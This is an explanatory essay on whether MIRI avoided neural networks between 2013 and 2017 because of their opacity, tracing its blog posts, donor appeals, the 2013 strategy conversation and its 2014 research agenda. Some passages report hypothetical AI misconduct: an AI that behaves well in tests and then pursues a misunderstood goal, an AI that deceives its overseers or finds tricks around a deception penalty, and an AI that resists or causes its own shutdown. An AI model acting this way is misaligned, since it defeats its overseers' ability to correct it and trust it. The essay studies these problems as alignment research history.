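# MIRI's published reasons for avoiding neural networks, 2013 to 2017

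## The dispute over MIRI and neural networks, and how documents can test it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or operators intend. Between 2013 and 2017, neural networks came to dominate AI research, while MIRI's small staff worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoners. Critics say MIRI missed the technology that mattered. Some defenders answer that it was aware of the technology and deliberately chose to work on something else. MIRI published a good deal in those years, so readers can check which reasons it gave at the time.

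### MIRI from 2013 to 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first wanted to build a superintelligence, and only later came to think that the danger of one deserved the attention. The institute took its present name in January 2013, after Singularity University had bought its annual conference and the two organizations wanted to stop people from confusing them. MIRI (2013) announced the change, gave its mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" and promised "a singular focus on research". MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) describes a narrower goal since early 2013, which was to help create a field of research on getting good outcomes from AI systems with highly general abilities. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches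 people across most intellectual tasks.

Two people ran MIRI in this period. Luke Muehlhauser had been executive director since 2011, and in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) he announced that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Nate Soares succeeded him in June 2015. Soares wrote in *Taking the reins at MIRI* that he had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while still at Google, and had since written a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. Yudkowsky remained on the research staff throughout. Because the director changed, a statement from 2014 and one from 2016 may express the views of different people.

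MIRI's research staff was small, with one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. The research team doubled from three to six over 2015 (Soares had moved from research to management), and MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reported seven fellows and assistant fellows.

Donors paid for nearly all of this. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) breaks down the income for the year from March 2013: $525,000 in cryptocurrency from Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Peter Thiel, $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, about $690,000 from other individuals and their employers' matching schemes, and nothing in grants. Soares's *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) reported $631,957 from 263 donors, which made it MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then. Total contributions reached $2,285,200 in 2016, from 571 funders. That sum includes $500,000 from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which recommended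 the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Because MIRI depended on donations, it had to keep explaining why its work deserved them, so appeals to donors form a large part of the evidence.

### A network that reads digits

A neural network is a system whose behavior depends on many numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts. For example, a small network that reads handwritten digits might take in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 brightness values. Each of 100 units multiplies every brightness value by a separate weight, adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Ten output units, one per digit, then compute weighted sums of those 100 results, and the digit with the largest sum is the network's answer. The network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights, not counting a constant that each unit also adds.

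A program sets these weights automatically. The builders start from random values and feed in thousands of pictures whose digits they already know. After each batch, the program measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. Deep learning uses the same method with many layers of units and far more weights.

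When training ends, the builders have a program that reads digits well and a list of 79,400 numbers. They can look up any number on the list and find, for example, that the weight from pixel 305 to unit 41 is −0.27. But training only reduced the error, without producing an explanation of what unit 41 is for or why a smudged 4 comes out as a 9. Opacity means that a system's builders cannot say how it reaches its outputs even though they can read every number in it. Researchers can sometimes work out a good deal by studying a finished network, but this requires a separate investigation after training.

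The gap hardly matters for a digit reader, because testing it on new images shows whether it works. But an AGI's builders could not test it beforehand in every situation where it might act. They would want to know why it behaves well in the tests, so they could judge whether it will keep behaving well elsewhere.

### A reasoner that bets on pi

MIRI's researchers mostly studied idealized agents, which are mathematical models of a reasoner or decision-maker, often with unlimited computing power, used in place of a working program. Logical induction, their best-known result of the period, is a good example. Scott Garrabrant led the work, which MIRI released in 2016.

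Suppose someone asks how likely it is that some very distant decimal digit of pi is a 7. A person who cannot calculate the digit would say one in ten, and that seems right. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the theory permits only 0 or 1, which leaves unexplained what makes one in ten right.

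Garrabrant treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. If the reasoner assigns a probability of 0.1 to the digit being a 7, it will buy or sell a ticket for ten cents that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The reasoner passes the test if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited sum. A reasoner that priced every such ticket at fifty cents would fail, because a trader could keep selling it tickets and profit without limit as the digits came in. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a procedure that passes this test exists. MIRI described the result as a simple way to understand idealized reasoning under limited resources.

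The procedure is far too slow for practical use, and it could not distinguish a handwritten 4 from a 9. But its inventors know why its probabilities are sensible, because they wrote down the definition and proved what follows from it.

People at MIRI gave more than one explanation of how such theory would make a real AI system safer. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the arguments for the largest part of MIRI's program into four, and found that its proponents had sometimes mixed them or left it unclear which one they meant. Two make only modest claims about the final product: the research might be incidentally useful, or it might clear up confused concepts. The other two call for a precise theory, and they have opposite implications for neural networks.

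According to one of these, a precise theory would let people build an AI from the ground up and know how it reasons. According to the other, it would let them predict any AI, including one that somebody else trained and nobody understands. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation, where P(*x*) means that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how system *x* will act. The builder needs a theory that makes P(*x*) true of at least one *x*, while the predictor needs one that makes it true of every *x*. A builder therefore has good reason to avoid neural networks and look for a clearer design, but a predictor does not, since an opaque network is the hard case that the theory must cover. So a statement that MIRI wanted to understand intelligence better does not by itself show that it wanted an alternative to neural networks.

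### The charge and the deliberate-bet defense

Critics say MIRI overlooked neural networks, the technology that mattered. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Clara Collier writes that Yudkowsky, like mainstream researchers of the time, saw little potential in deep learning and remained highly skeptical of neural networks for years. She adds that he has since admitted the mistake.

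According to the deliberate-bet defense, MIRI chose to avoid neural networks because it judged them too opaque to align. On this account, it tried to find a kind of AI that people could understand, expecting to fail but thinking the attempt worthwhile. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave roughly this defense in 2021.

MIRI employee Duncan Sabien offered a different defense in the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), writing that deep learning against symbolic AI (AI built from explicit rules and logic) "was never a crux". He argued that any system capable enough to do what people most want from AI would be extremely hard to align, whatever its architecture. He did not present this as an authoritative statement of Yudkowsky's views. He allowed one exception, that some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible at all, and the deliberate-bet defense depends entirely on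 that exception.

Both sides tend to conflate the forecast that neural networks will not lead to AGI with the judgment that, if they do, nobody will be able to align the result. A person can hold either belief or both. The success of deep learning since 2012 is strong evidence against the forecast but very little evidence either way about the safety judgment. So an old remark by Yudkowsky that neural networks were overrated does not show that he thought they could be aligned, and an old warning about their opacity does not show that he expected them to lead to AGI.

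The defense is right only if MIRI judged neural networks too opaque to be safe and also thought they were promising. If MIRI had thought they were a dead end, it would have avoided them anyway, and their opacity would have played no part in the decision. It therefore helps to split the defense into five claims and look for evidence of each one separately.

| Claim | What the defense asserts | What MIRI would have to have written |
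|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Networks that nobody understands would be too hard to align. | That the builders' lack of understanding is itself an obstacle to alignment, with neural networks or similar systems in view |
| Expectation | MIRI thought such networks might well become the first AGI. | A forecast that gives them a serious chance |
| Choice | MIRI gave opacity as a reason for working on something else. | An explicit link from opacity to its selection of research problems |
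| Alternative | The work aimed at a more understandable way to build AI. | That the research should lead to a different way of building, beyond a better theory of reasoning |
| Odds | MIRI thought success unlikely but worth the attempt. | A low estimate of its own chances, with a reason to try regardless |

The choice claim matters most, because the bet was deliberate only if that claim is true. It is also the easiest claim to read into a text that doesn't make it. An author can complain about opaque systems on one page and describe a research program on the next without saying that the complaint led to the program.

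### What counts as evidence

A claim is on record if MIRI, or someone writing on its behalf, stated it in a dated public text. Later recollection is much weaker evidence. A critic posting as Yarrow wrote under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that as late as about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Yarrow added a correction in January 2026, after finding old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger. Yarrow had misremembered important details and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. The same caution applies to a defense that a MIRI employee wrote in 2021 about decisions from 2013 or 2014. Later accounts can also get simple dates wrong, as when Collier puts the institute's change of name in 2014, a year late.

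*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, published in December 2017, illustrates how the standard works. In it, MIRI told donors that a project building AGI would need "a strong white-boxed system understanding", meaning that its developers should know which problem each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact. Leading researchers would therefore have to steer toward designs that are relatively easy to understand and align, and MIRI presented its own research as helping them do so. This is close to the alternative claim and also gives the opacity claim some support. But the passage does not name neural networks, and because it comes from the last month of the period, it is poor evidence of why MIRI had chosen its problems three or four years earlier.

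Public documents can show the reasons MIRI stated, but not its actual motives, although reasons stated at the time were at least not made up afterwards. MIRI's staff may have worked on logic and decision theory because they were good at those subjects, or because supporters liked the results. When MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 why they had given, about half of the roughly 35 who replied mentioned excitement about the new technical research. In its review of 2014, MIRI said it had turned to technical problems because of its comparative advantage. But it was comparing technical work with outreach and coalition-building, which it left to other institutes, so the remark does not settle why it preferred one kind of technical work to another.

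Omissions also need careful interpretation. In the same review, MIRI lists 14 technical papers and reports and never mentions neural networks. This is little evidence either way, because an annual report isn't where one expects an organization to argue against research it decided not to do. An omission is stronger evidence in a document where one would expect MIRI to give the reason, such as an explanation of how it picks its problems or a reply to someone who had asked about deep learning. To deny the reason, MIRI would have had to write something like that neural networks had little chance of reaching AGI, or that its theory was equally useful for every kind of AI.

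The audience may also explain why an argument is missing from the documents. Of those 35 or so donors, 21 had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts, and someone writing for them could leave out an argument they already knew. But this possibility doesn't show that MIRI held the missing argument.

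## What MIRI had said about neural networks before its 2014 agenda

In 2008, six years before MIRI's agenda, Yudkowsky argued in a few sentences of a book chapter that neural networks are opaque. The chapter appeared in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. That November he also wrote a blog post that mocked the enthusiasm for neural networks. The chapter and the post give quite different impressions of his objections to neural networks.

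### Two texts from 2008

In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued against leaving safety until an AGI was nearly finished. He used the term Friendly AI for an AI that has humane values and keeps them as it improves itself, and wrote that nobody can invent Friendliness when it becomes necessary and add it to a polished design. His examples were neural networks and evolutionary programming, which had both become powerful through decades of slow adjustment. He wrote that neural networks are opaque, because the user has no idea how they make their decisions, and that they "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". He added that their developers had not been thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI.

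Evolutionary programming makes random changes to a set of candidate programs, tests them, keeps those that score best and repeats. Yudkowsky objected that chance plays too large a part. The winning program does what its builders asked in the situations they tested, but it may also do something else. He feared that the field would develop mature techniques that together produce an unsafe AGI, and that building a safe one would mean redoing decades of work. He could hardly have feared this if he had been sure that existing techniques would not lead to AGI. The chapter therefore supports the opacity claim and slightly supports the expectation claim, although Yudkowsky did not estimate how likely neural networks in particular were to lead to AGI.

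The blog post, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, is mainly about marketing. (Connectionism is an older name for research on neural networks.) Strangers kept asking Yudkowsky whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if he had to be on one side or the other. He blamed researchers who had promoted neural networks as a revolt against logic when they were really a piece of calculus. To show this, he recounted their history. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 could learn only very simple distinctions, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969. Backpropagation, which made it possible to train networks with several layers, arrived in 1974 by Yudkowsky's count. He thought the idea so obvious in hindsight that the seventeen-year wait astonished him. If mathematics moves that slowly, he argued, people who expect AI in thirty years have no excuse for putting off the theory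 of Friendliness. This argument for starting on theory early would apply equally if neural networks were perfectly transparent.

Yudkowsky was dismissive of neural networks, noting that they had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but he added that he didn't think this fact alone supported any particular conclusion. He was much harsher about old-style symbolic AI, which he believed would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. MinibearRex (2012) reposted *Logical or Connectionist AI?* on the forum LessWrong with a summary that described the two approaches as just two designs out of many. Yudkowsky's post fits Collier's picture of him as a skeptic, but it isn't a forecast that neural networks would fail, and people still argue about how much skepticism to read into it. In a printed reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Colin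 Allen reports that Yudkowsky also attributed the early belief in intelligent neural networks to "wishful thinking".

In the blog post, Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network is "more analyzable" than a symbolic program, which seems at odds with the chapter. His reason was that a network does more of the real cognitive work on a chip, where he can look at it. In a symbolic program, a person types in a token such as "Human(Socrates)", and most of the thinking has happened in that person's head. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because a researcher can see every step of a network's work and still not know why it reached a decision. But the remark does rule out one reading of the deliberate-bet defense, in which the clearer alternative Yudkowsky wanted was the hand-written rules that the field had tried before neural networks.

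### What an engineer can check

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2014), a chapter he wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It appeared online in July 2014, though Muehlhauser was already quoting it in August 2013. The chapter describes a hypothetical bank that uses a machine learning program to judge loan applications. The program is not given applicants' race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities), an auditor may be able to discover that it uses applicants' addresses.

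The difference remains even when both programs are equally accurate. Suppose the bank asks sixty yes-or-no questions and trains a decision tree and a neural network on its old loans, and each predicts repayment correctly 95 percent of the time. The tree uses only three of the answers:

- Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If yes, reject.
- If no, does the applicant have a steady job? If yes, approve.
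- If no, has the applicant lived in one of the districts on a list? If yes, reject; if no, approve.

Sixty yes-or-no answers allow about 10¹⁸ different applicants, too many to try one at a time. But the tree sorts them all into four groups, and an engineer can read what happens to each. She can be certain that the tree will never refuse anyone with a steady job and no missed payments. She can also see that the district matters only for people without a steady job. If she suspects that it stands in for race, she can delete the question and know exactly whose results could change.

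Now suppose the network has fifty units in its middle layer, which gives it 60 × 50 + 50 = 3,050 weights. The engineer can run it on any applicant and look up the fifty weights attached to the district question. She can't learn from these weights how the district affects the decision, because each unit passes on its sum only if the sum is positive, and that also depends on the other fifty-nine answers. The district might make no difference to most applicants and decide the outcome for a few. If she tries a million applicants and the network never refuses one with a steady job and a clean record, she has covered about a trillionth of the possible combinations of answers. Special tools can sometimes prove such a fact about a network this small, but she can't prove it by reading the weights.

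Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example is about accountability: an auditor wants to explain a decision that has already harmed someone. It is not about the future behavior of an AGI.

### Transparency as a research priority

Muehlhauser made the connection to AGI in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a long post from August 2013 that consists mostly of quotations from engineers. Nusser reported in 2009 that specialists in safety-related fields distrust even highly accurate neural networks, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on every possible input. Nusser also found that the methods with the best predictions tend to be the hardest to interpret. Muehlhauser agreed that this trend holds broadly and named deep learning as another popular technique that tends to be opaque. He wrote that reliability should come before capability for a safety-critical system, "and especially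 for AGI".

Muehlhauser's account was more favorable to logical methods. Developers using these methods write the program's information as statements with exact meanings, so other people can examine the statements and sometimes prove that the program meets its specification. Engineers had already done this for parts of flight controllers, pacemakers and operating systems. But Muehlhauser also quoted people who doubted how much the method could achieve. A proof is only as good as the specification, which depends on someone foreseeing the relevant hazards. In one celebrated project, engineers had applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

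Muehlhauser concluded that people could make future AI more likely to be safe by investing disproportionately in transparent methods, "and also in techniques for increasing the transparency of typically opaque AI methods". The first half of this resembles the deliberate-bet defense, but following the second half would have led some researchers to work directly on neural networks. He mentioned examples of such work, including attempts to extract readable rules from a trained network and an exercise by Andrew Ng that finds which image would most strongly activate a given unit. He thought the rule-extraction methods were still primitive but likely to improve with research.

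Muehlhauser called the argument "one common view" and did not present it as MIRI's position, either. In a companion post to *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, he said he wanted to start a discussion of which parts were wrong or did not apply well to AGI. He thought a logical program with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure this would hold with 100,000 of each. He also thought a good user interface might matter as much as the choice of method. Yudkowsky commented on a draft, so he knew the argument, but the post does not explain MIRI's choice of problems.

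### The reasons MIRI gave for doing mathematics

MIRI had given different reasons for that choice four months earlier. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* announced a move toward mathematical research on Friendly AI and compared it with two alternatives, strategic research (forecasting AI's development and finding useful interventions) and philosophy. It said that good strategic research was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it, and that MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI, thanks largely to Yudkowsky. It also said that mathematics attracted academics' attention more easily, since a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting MIRI's views about the future. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of its posting. Muehlhauser's *Greetings from The Executive Director* gave supporters the same explanation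 in the spring newsletter.

The strategy post does not mention machine learning. This omission matters somewhat because the post explains how MIRI chose its research, but MIRI was comparing mathematics with philosophy and forecasting, which it could do without mentioning neural networks.

MIRI's research problems imply more about architecture than its stated reasons do. Its main example of a clear mathematical problem was the Löbian obstacle, which concerns an agent that rewrites itself. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor in general, it must prove in *T* that whatever *T* proves is true. This means proving □φ → φ for every relevant statement φ, where □φ means "*T* proves φ". But by Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. If *T*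 proved □φ → φ for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

This obstacle arises for an agent that relies on proofs, which an ordinary trained network does not, so MIRI was studying a very different sort of machine. But the researchers hoped this simplified problem would teach them something about self-modification in general. The mathematics does not show whether they had neural networks in mind when they chose it.

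In MIRI's November 2013 post *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Muehlhauser gave another reason for using mathematics. People had argued about cause and effect for centuries before Judea Pearl and others turned the question into mathematics in the 1990s, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data. He thought Friendly AI had to follow the same path. He also warned that a formula can look like a complete answer when it isn't one. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and gives simpler ones more weight. Some sophisticated people believed it had solved the problem of induction, but for subtle reasons it had not. He thought a philosophical mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AGI. This argument for precise concepts applies whatever the AGI consists of, and the post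 doesn't discuss machine learning.

Neither MIRI's summer 2013 appeal to donors nor its winter appeal gave opacity as a reason to donate. The *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013), with up to $200,000 in matching funds, listed six papers, two workshops and plans to recruit "top-level math talent". The winter appeal, with up to $250,000 from Peter Thiel, included the post on transparency in a list of nine new analyses, but only by its title. Appeals that list achievements, like annual reviews, are weak evidence about the arguments they leave out. The people MIRI gathered matched its stated program. In its review of the year's Friendly AI research, MIRI counted 35 researchers at five workshops. Of the fifteen with doctorates, nine had theirs in mathematics and four in computer science. In July 2014, MIRI reported in its *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) that it had hired two workshop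 participants, Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who were about to present papers at the Vienna Summer of Logic and two AI conferences.

### The conversation of October 2013

MIRI said more to people who doubted its strategy. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) summarized their disagreements on its blog in January and linked to an edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

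Early on, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to some AGI project thirty years in the future, and that the project would have to take safety seriously from the ground up. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared this to autopilot software, whose designers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee certain things about its behavior. He said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that this was a very different architecture from one designed with safety in mind. The remark was a spoken aside and referred to "machine learning" rather than "neural networks", but it comes closest to the expectation claim of anything in MIRI's publications of 2013 and early 2014.

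Amodei then asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system into a Friendly AI if Google built one about as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical methods much like a neural network. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to, if people understood the learning algorithm, if the learned parameters stayed separate from it, and if the module only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He wasn't sure how much anyone could do with such a module. He worried about an opaque process choosing the system's actions, above all its changes to itself. He was also much more worried about existing algorithms running on a moon-sized computer than about the same algorithms at their current power.

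This objection is narrower than the one in the deliberate-bet defense. Yudkowsky would accept a learned component inside a design that people understood, but he did not think people could start with a large collection of such components and put a safe architecture on top.

The argument about why opacity matters was mainly about testing. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust. Yudkowsky accepted that if a thousand draws from a barrel all come out well, the next draw from the same barrel probably will too. But he said this guarantee doesn't carry over to an AI that becomes far more intelligent, because it is no longer drawing from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that wants people to smile and at first can only achieve this by making them happy. The programmers watch it produce happiness 10,000 times. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers the world in smiley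 faces. The AI knew the difference all along, and the programmers had misunderstood its goal. He said that the less programmers can see of an AI's internals, the more likely it is to fail in a way they don't notice coming. They may know that it recognized the last thousand cats without being able to identify the parameter that made it do so.

Steinhardt and Amodei found the smiling AI implausible. They thought a system with such a crude grasp of what it was doing would break down long before it became dangerous, because any capable system has to cope with constantly changing circumstances. Yudkowsky replied that this works for beliefs but not for values. He argued that an AI that believes things fall upward will soon see evidence that it is wrong, but if a tenth of its goals are wrong, nothing it observes will reveal the error. The disagreement mattered for neural networks because, if Steinhardt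 and Amodei were right, making a system capable would also remove many of the dangerous failures, and its builders would have less need to examine its internals. Steinhardt and Amodei also expected that examining the internal state of a question-answering AI would not be too hard, while Yudkowsky thought that a program's internals are often opaque at first and only partly clear later.

According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI would instead have to rely on "lawful probabilistic reasoning combined with a transparent utility function", where a utility function is a formal statement of what the system is trying to achieve. The wording is good evidence of his view because he rewrote his own entries after finding Steinhardt's version poor. He wanted the machine to prove theorems about its own reasoning, so that each time it modified itself it could be sure of not making that reasoning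 worse. He did not mean that it would prove theorems about the world, and he told the others that first-order logic was a bad fit for that job.

Of these texts, the conversation is the one in which doubts about ability and doubts about safety appear side by side:

| Text | What neural networks or similar methods could do | Whether people could make them safe |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | Had grown powerful over decades | Opaque, and hard to make otherwise |
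| Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post | Thirty years without real AI, which proves nothing by itself | "More analyzable" than symbolic AI |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | No doubt raised in the bank example | Reasons for a decision may be nearly impossible to find |
| MIRI's post on transparency | Among the most capable methods | Hard to verify, though better tools might help |
| Open Philanthropy's transcript | Muehlhauser: probably part of the fastest route to AGI. Yudkowsky: commercial AI would stay well below human levels of abstraction | Usable as a component, dangerous as the part that sets policy |

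All five were public by July 2014. The opacity claim was therefore public well before the agenda, and so was the alternative claim, in Yudkowsky's demand for lawful reasoning and a transparent utility function. The expectation claim rests mainly on Muehlhauser's remark about the kluge, and Yudkowsky's view of commercial AI somewhat conflicts with that claim.

The claim about MIRI's choice of research problems is harder to judge. Karnofsky first asked what MIRI was working on and why, and Yudkowsky answered that civilization did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own. A little later, Karnofsky asked whether the work was likely to have a direct impact and whether it was aimed at the right people, and Yudkowsky then brought up building safety in from the ground up. That is a reason to study designs unlike the ones in use, but he did not connect it to MIRI's choice of research problems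 in that answer. Muehlhauser said he had moved MIRI toward technical research because nobody else would do it, it would yield strategic insights, it attracted the cleverest people and academics paid attention to it. He added that Yudkowsky's reasons were more concentrated than his own.

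## The 2014 research agenda and its tests for choosing problems

Fourteen months after that conversation, MIRI published an account, written by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of which problems it worked on and why. MIRI released it on 23 December 2014, with a list of six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The original version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), gives the reasons for choosing problems at the end. The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), puts them near the front. It keeps the 2014 report number, although MIRI announced the new title only in July 2016. If MIRI had picked its problems in order to avoid neural networks, one would expect to find that reason here.

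### Four tests for a research problem

Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused, and impossible to hand over safely to earlier versions of the AI. A researcher considering machine learning at the end of 2014 could have used these tests to choose between making image recognition more accurate and finding out how a trained network reaches its answers.

A tractable problem is concrete, and researchers can make progress on it immediately. Soares and Fallenstein thought that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system could hardly begin until there was a working design for one, so they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whenever it arrived. Our researcher could start either of her projects immediately, but she couldn't know whether her findings about a 2014 network would apply to an AGI. If she expected AGI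 to be a larger network of the same kind, she already had a crude design to study, but theory was the safer choice if she had no idea what AGI would look like. The result of this test depends on a forecast about neural networks, which the agenda doesn't include.

An uncrowded problem has few people working on it, and ordinary AI research may never solve it. This test counts against image recognition, which was already popular, much more than against explaining trained networks. The agenda's example of a crowded subject was program verification, the kind of formal proof that Muehlhauser had praised sixteen months earlier. The agenda called it absolutely crucial for reliable software but left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it, so MIRI wasn't simply choosing the most transparent approach available.

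A focused problem helps people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. The authors feared that powerful AI might arrive long before the tools for using it safely. Better image recognition fails this test. Explaining networks might pass, although it could also help people build stronger ones. The authors admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty had the same drawback and sounded to some people like generic AI theory. They answered that the theory would help with alignment much more than with capability, and a researcher who studied the insides of networks could have given a similar answer. (When Soares (2015), in *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, restated the tests for another institute three months later, he left this one out.)

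The last test is whether people could leave the work to a future AI. An AI with poor vision would usually want to see better, whatever its goals, so people could leave much of computer vision to a capable automated engineer. But they couldn't rely on an AI that had reasons to deceive them to design a method for preventing deception. The authors added that people can only delegate a task they understand. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better ways to approximate it, but before the theory existed, nobody could have checked a machine's answer about how to revise one's confidence in a belief. This test counts against working on vision and language, where deep learning was advancing fastest, but not against working on explanations of how networks work, because an AI with the wrong goals might give a false explanation of itself.

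None of the four tests mentions opacity. They exclude most work on making networks more capable, but they don't exclude work on understanding them.

### The three parts of the program

The largest part, highly reliable agent designs, is about how to build an agent that dependably pursues any goal at all. It has four topics, and the first, realistic world-models, is covered more fully below. In decision theory, the main example is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that handles this case and harder ones, such as a copy that matches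 the agent only 98 percent of the time.

Logical uncertainty concerns problems such as how to bet on a distant digit of pi. The fourth topic, Vingean reflection, concerns how agents can judge successors smarter than themselves, and includes the Löbian obstacle. The authors anticipated the objection that this obstacle only affects agents that reason by formal proof. They agreed that practical agents would have to reason about such successors under uncertainty, but replied that many of the same difficulties had appeared in early probabilistic logics.

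Error tolerance, the second part of the program, is about AI that lets people correct it. The shutdown problem is to find preferences that make an AI switch itself off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Simply penalizing deception seemed hopeless to MIRI's researchers, because the AI would look for tricks that fell outside the definition.

The third part, value specification, comes closest to machine learning. People can't write down a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, but they can write a program that learns to recognize them from examples. The authors hoped an AI could learn human values in a similar way. But they warned of a failure much like Yudkowsky's smiley faces, in which an AI trained on examples of happy people builds large numbers of smiling puppets. They wanted the AI to notice which distinctions the examples don't settle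 and ask its operators about them. So they were willing to use a learning system. Their worry here was that many different goals fit the same examples, which would be true even if people could read every step of the system's reasoning.

### Chess with unlimited computing power

The 2014 research agenda used an analogy from chess to justify studying idealized models. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in algebra follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every game has ended, and then works backward. Leaving draws aside, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Otherwise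 it is a loss.

No computer can build the whole tree of possible chess games, but Shannon's procedure is a brute-force solution, meaning it would solve chess given unlimited computing power. Engineers can use it to work out what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that trustworthy shortcuts are much easier to design once people know exactly what the shortcuts are for. They wanted a comparable solution for general intelligence.

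### An agent inside the world it models

The work of Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter came closest to Shannon's tree. Solomonoff (1964) imagined a predictor that receives a sequence of zeros and ones, one at a time, and predicts the next. It considers every computer program that might be producing the sequence. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor drops each program as soon as it predicts a bit incorrectly, and combines the remaining programs' predictions of the next bit according to their weights.

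Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 15-bit program prints 01 five times and then only ones. The first has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second, so if only these two were left, the predictor would give the next bit a 32/33 chance (about 97 percent) of being 0. If the next bit were 1 instead, the predictor would drop the first program and keep the second. As long as some computable process generates the sequence, the right program is on the list from the start, and the predictions eventually become accurate.

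Hutter's agent, AIXI, also acts. On each turn it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could take its actions as input and return what it has seen so far. For each policy π, that is, each complete plan for what to do in response to whatever happens, it calculates

*V*(π) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ × *R*(π),

where the sum covers all the remaining programs, *n* is the length of each, and *R*(π) is the total reward the policy would earn if that program were the real world. AIXI follows the policy with the highest *V*. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter used the same setting to define a universal measure of intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein considered this the type of formalization they were looking for, but they thought it described the wrong situation.

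AIXI acts on the world from outside. Suppose it controlled a robot standing beside a hydraulic press, and its computer was inside the robot. Every program on AIXI's list accepts an endless sequence of actions from AIXI. The programs can represent worlds in which its camera goes dark and its later actions have no effect, but they cannot represent a world in which the press destroys the computer and AIXI stops choosing actions, or one in which a damaged chip makes it choose differently.

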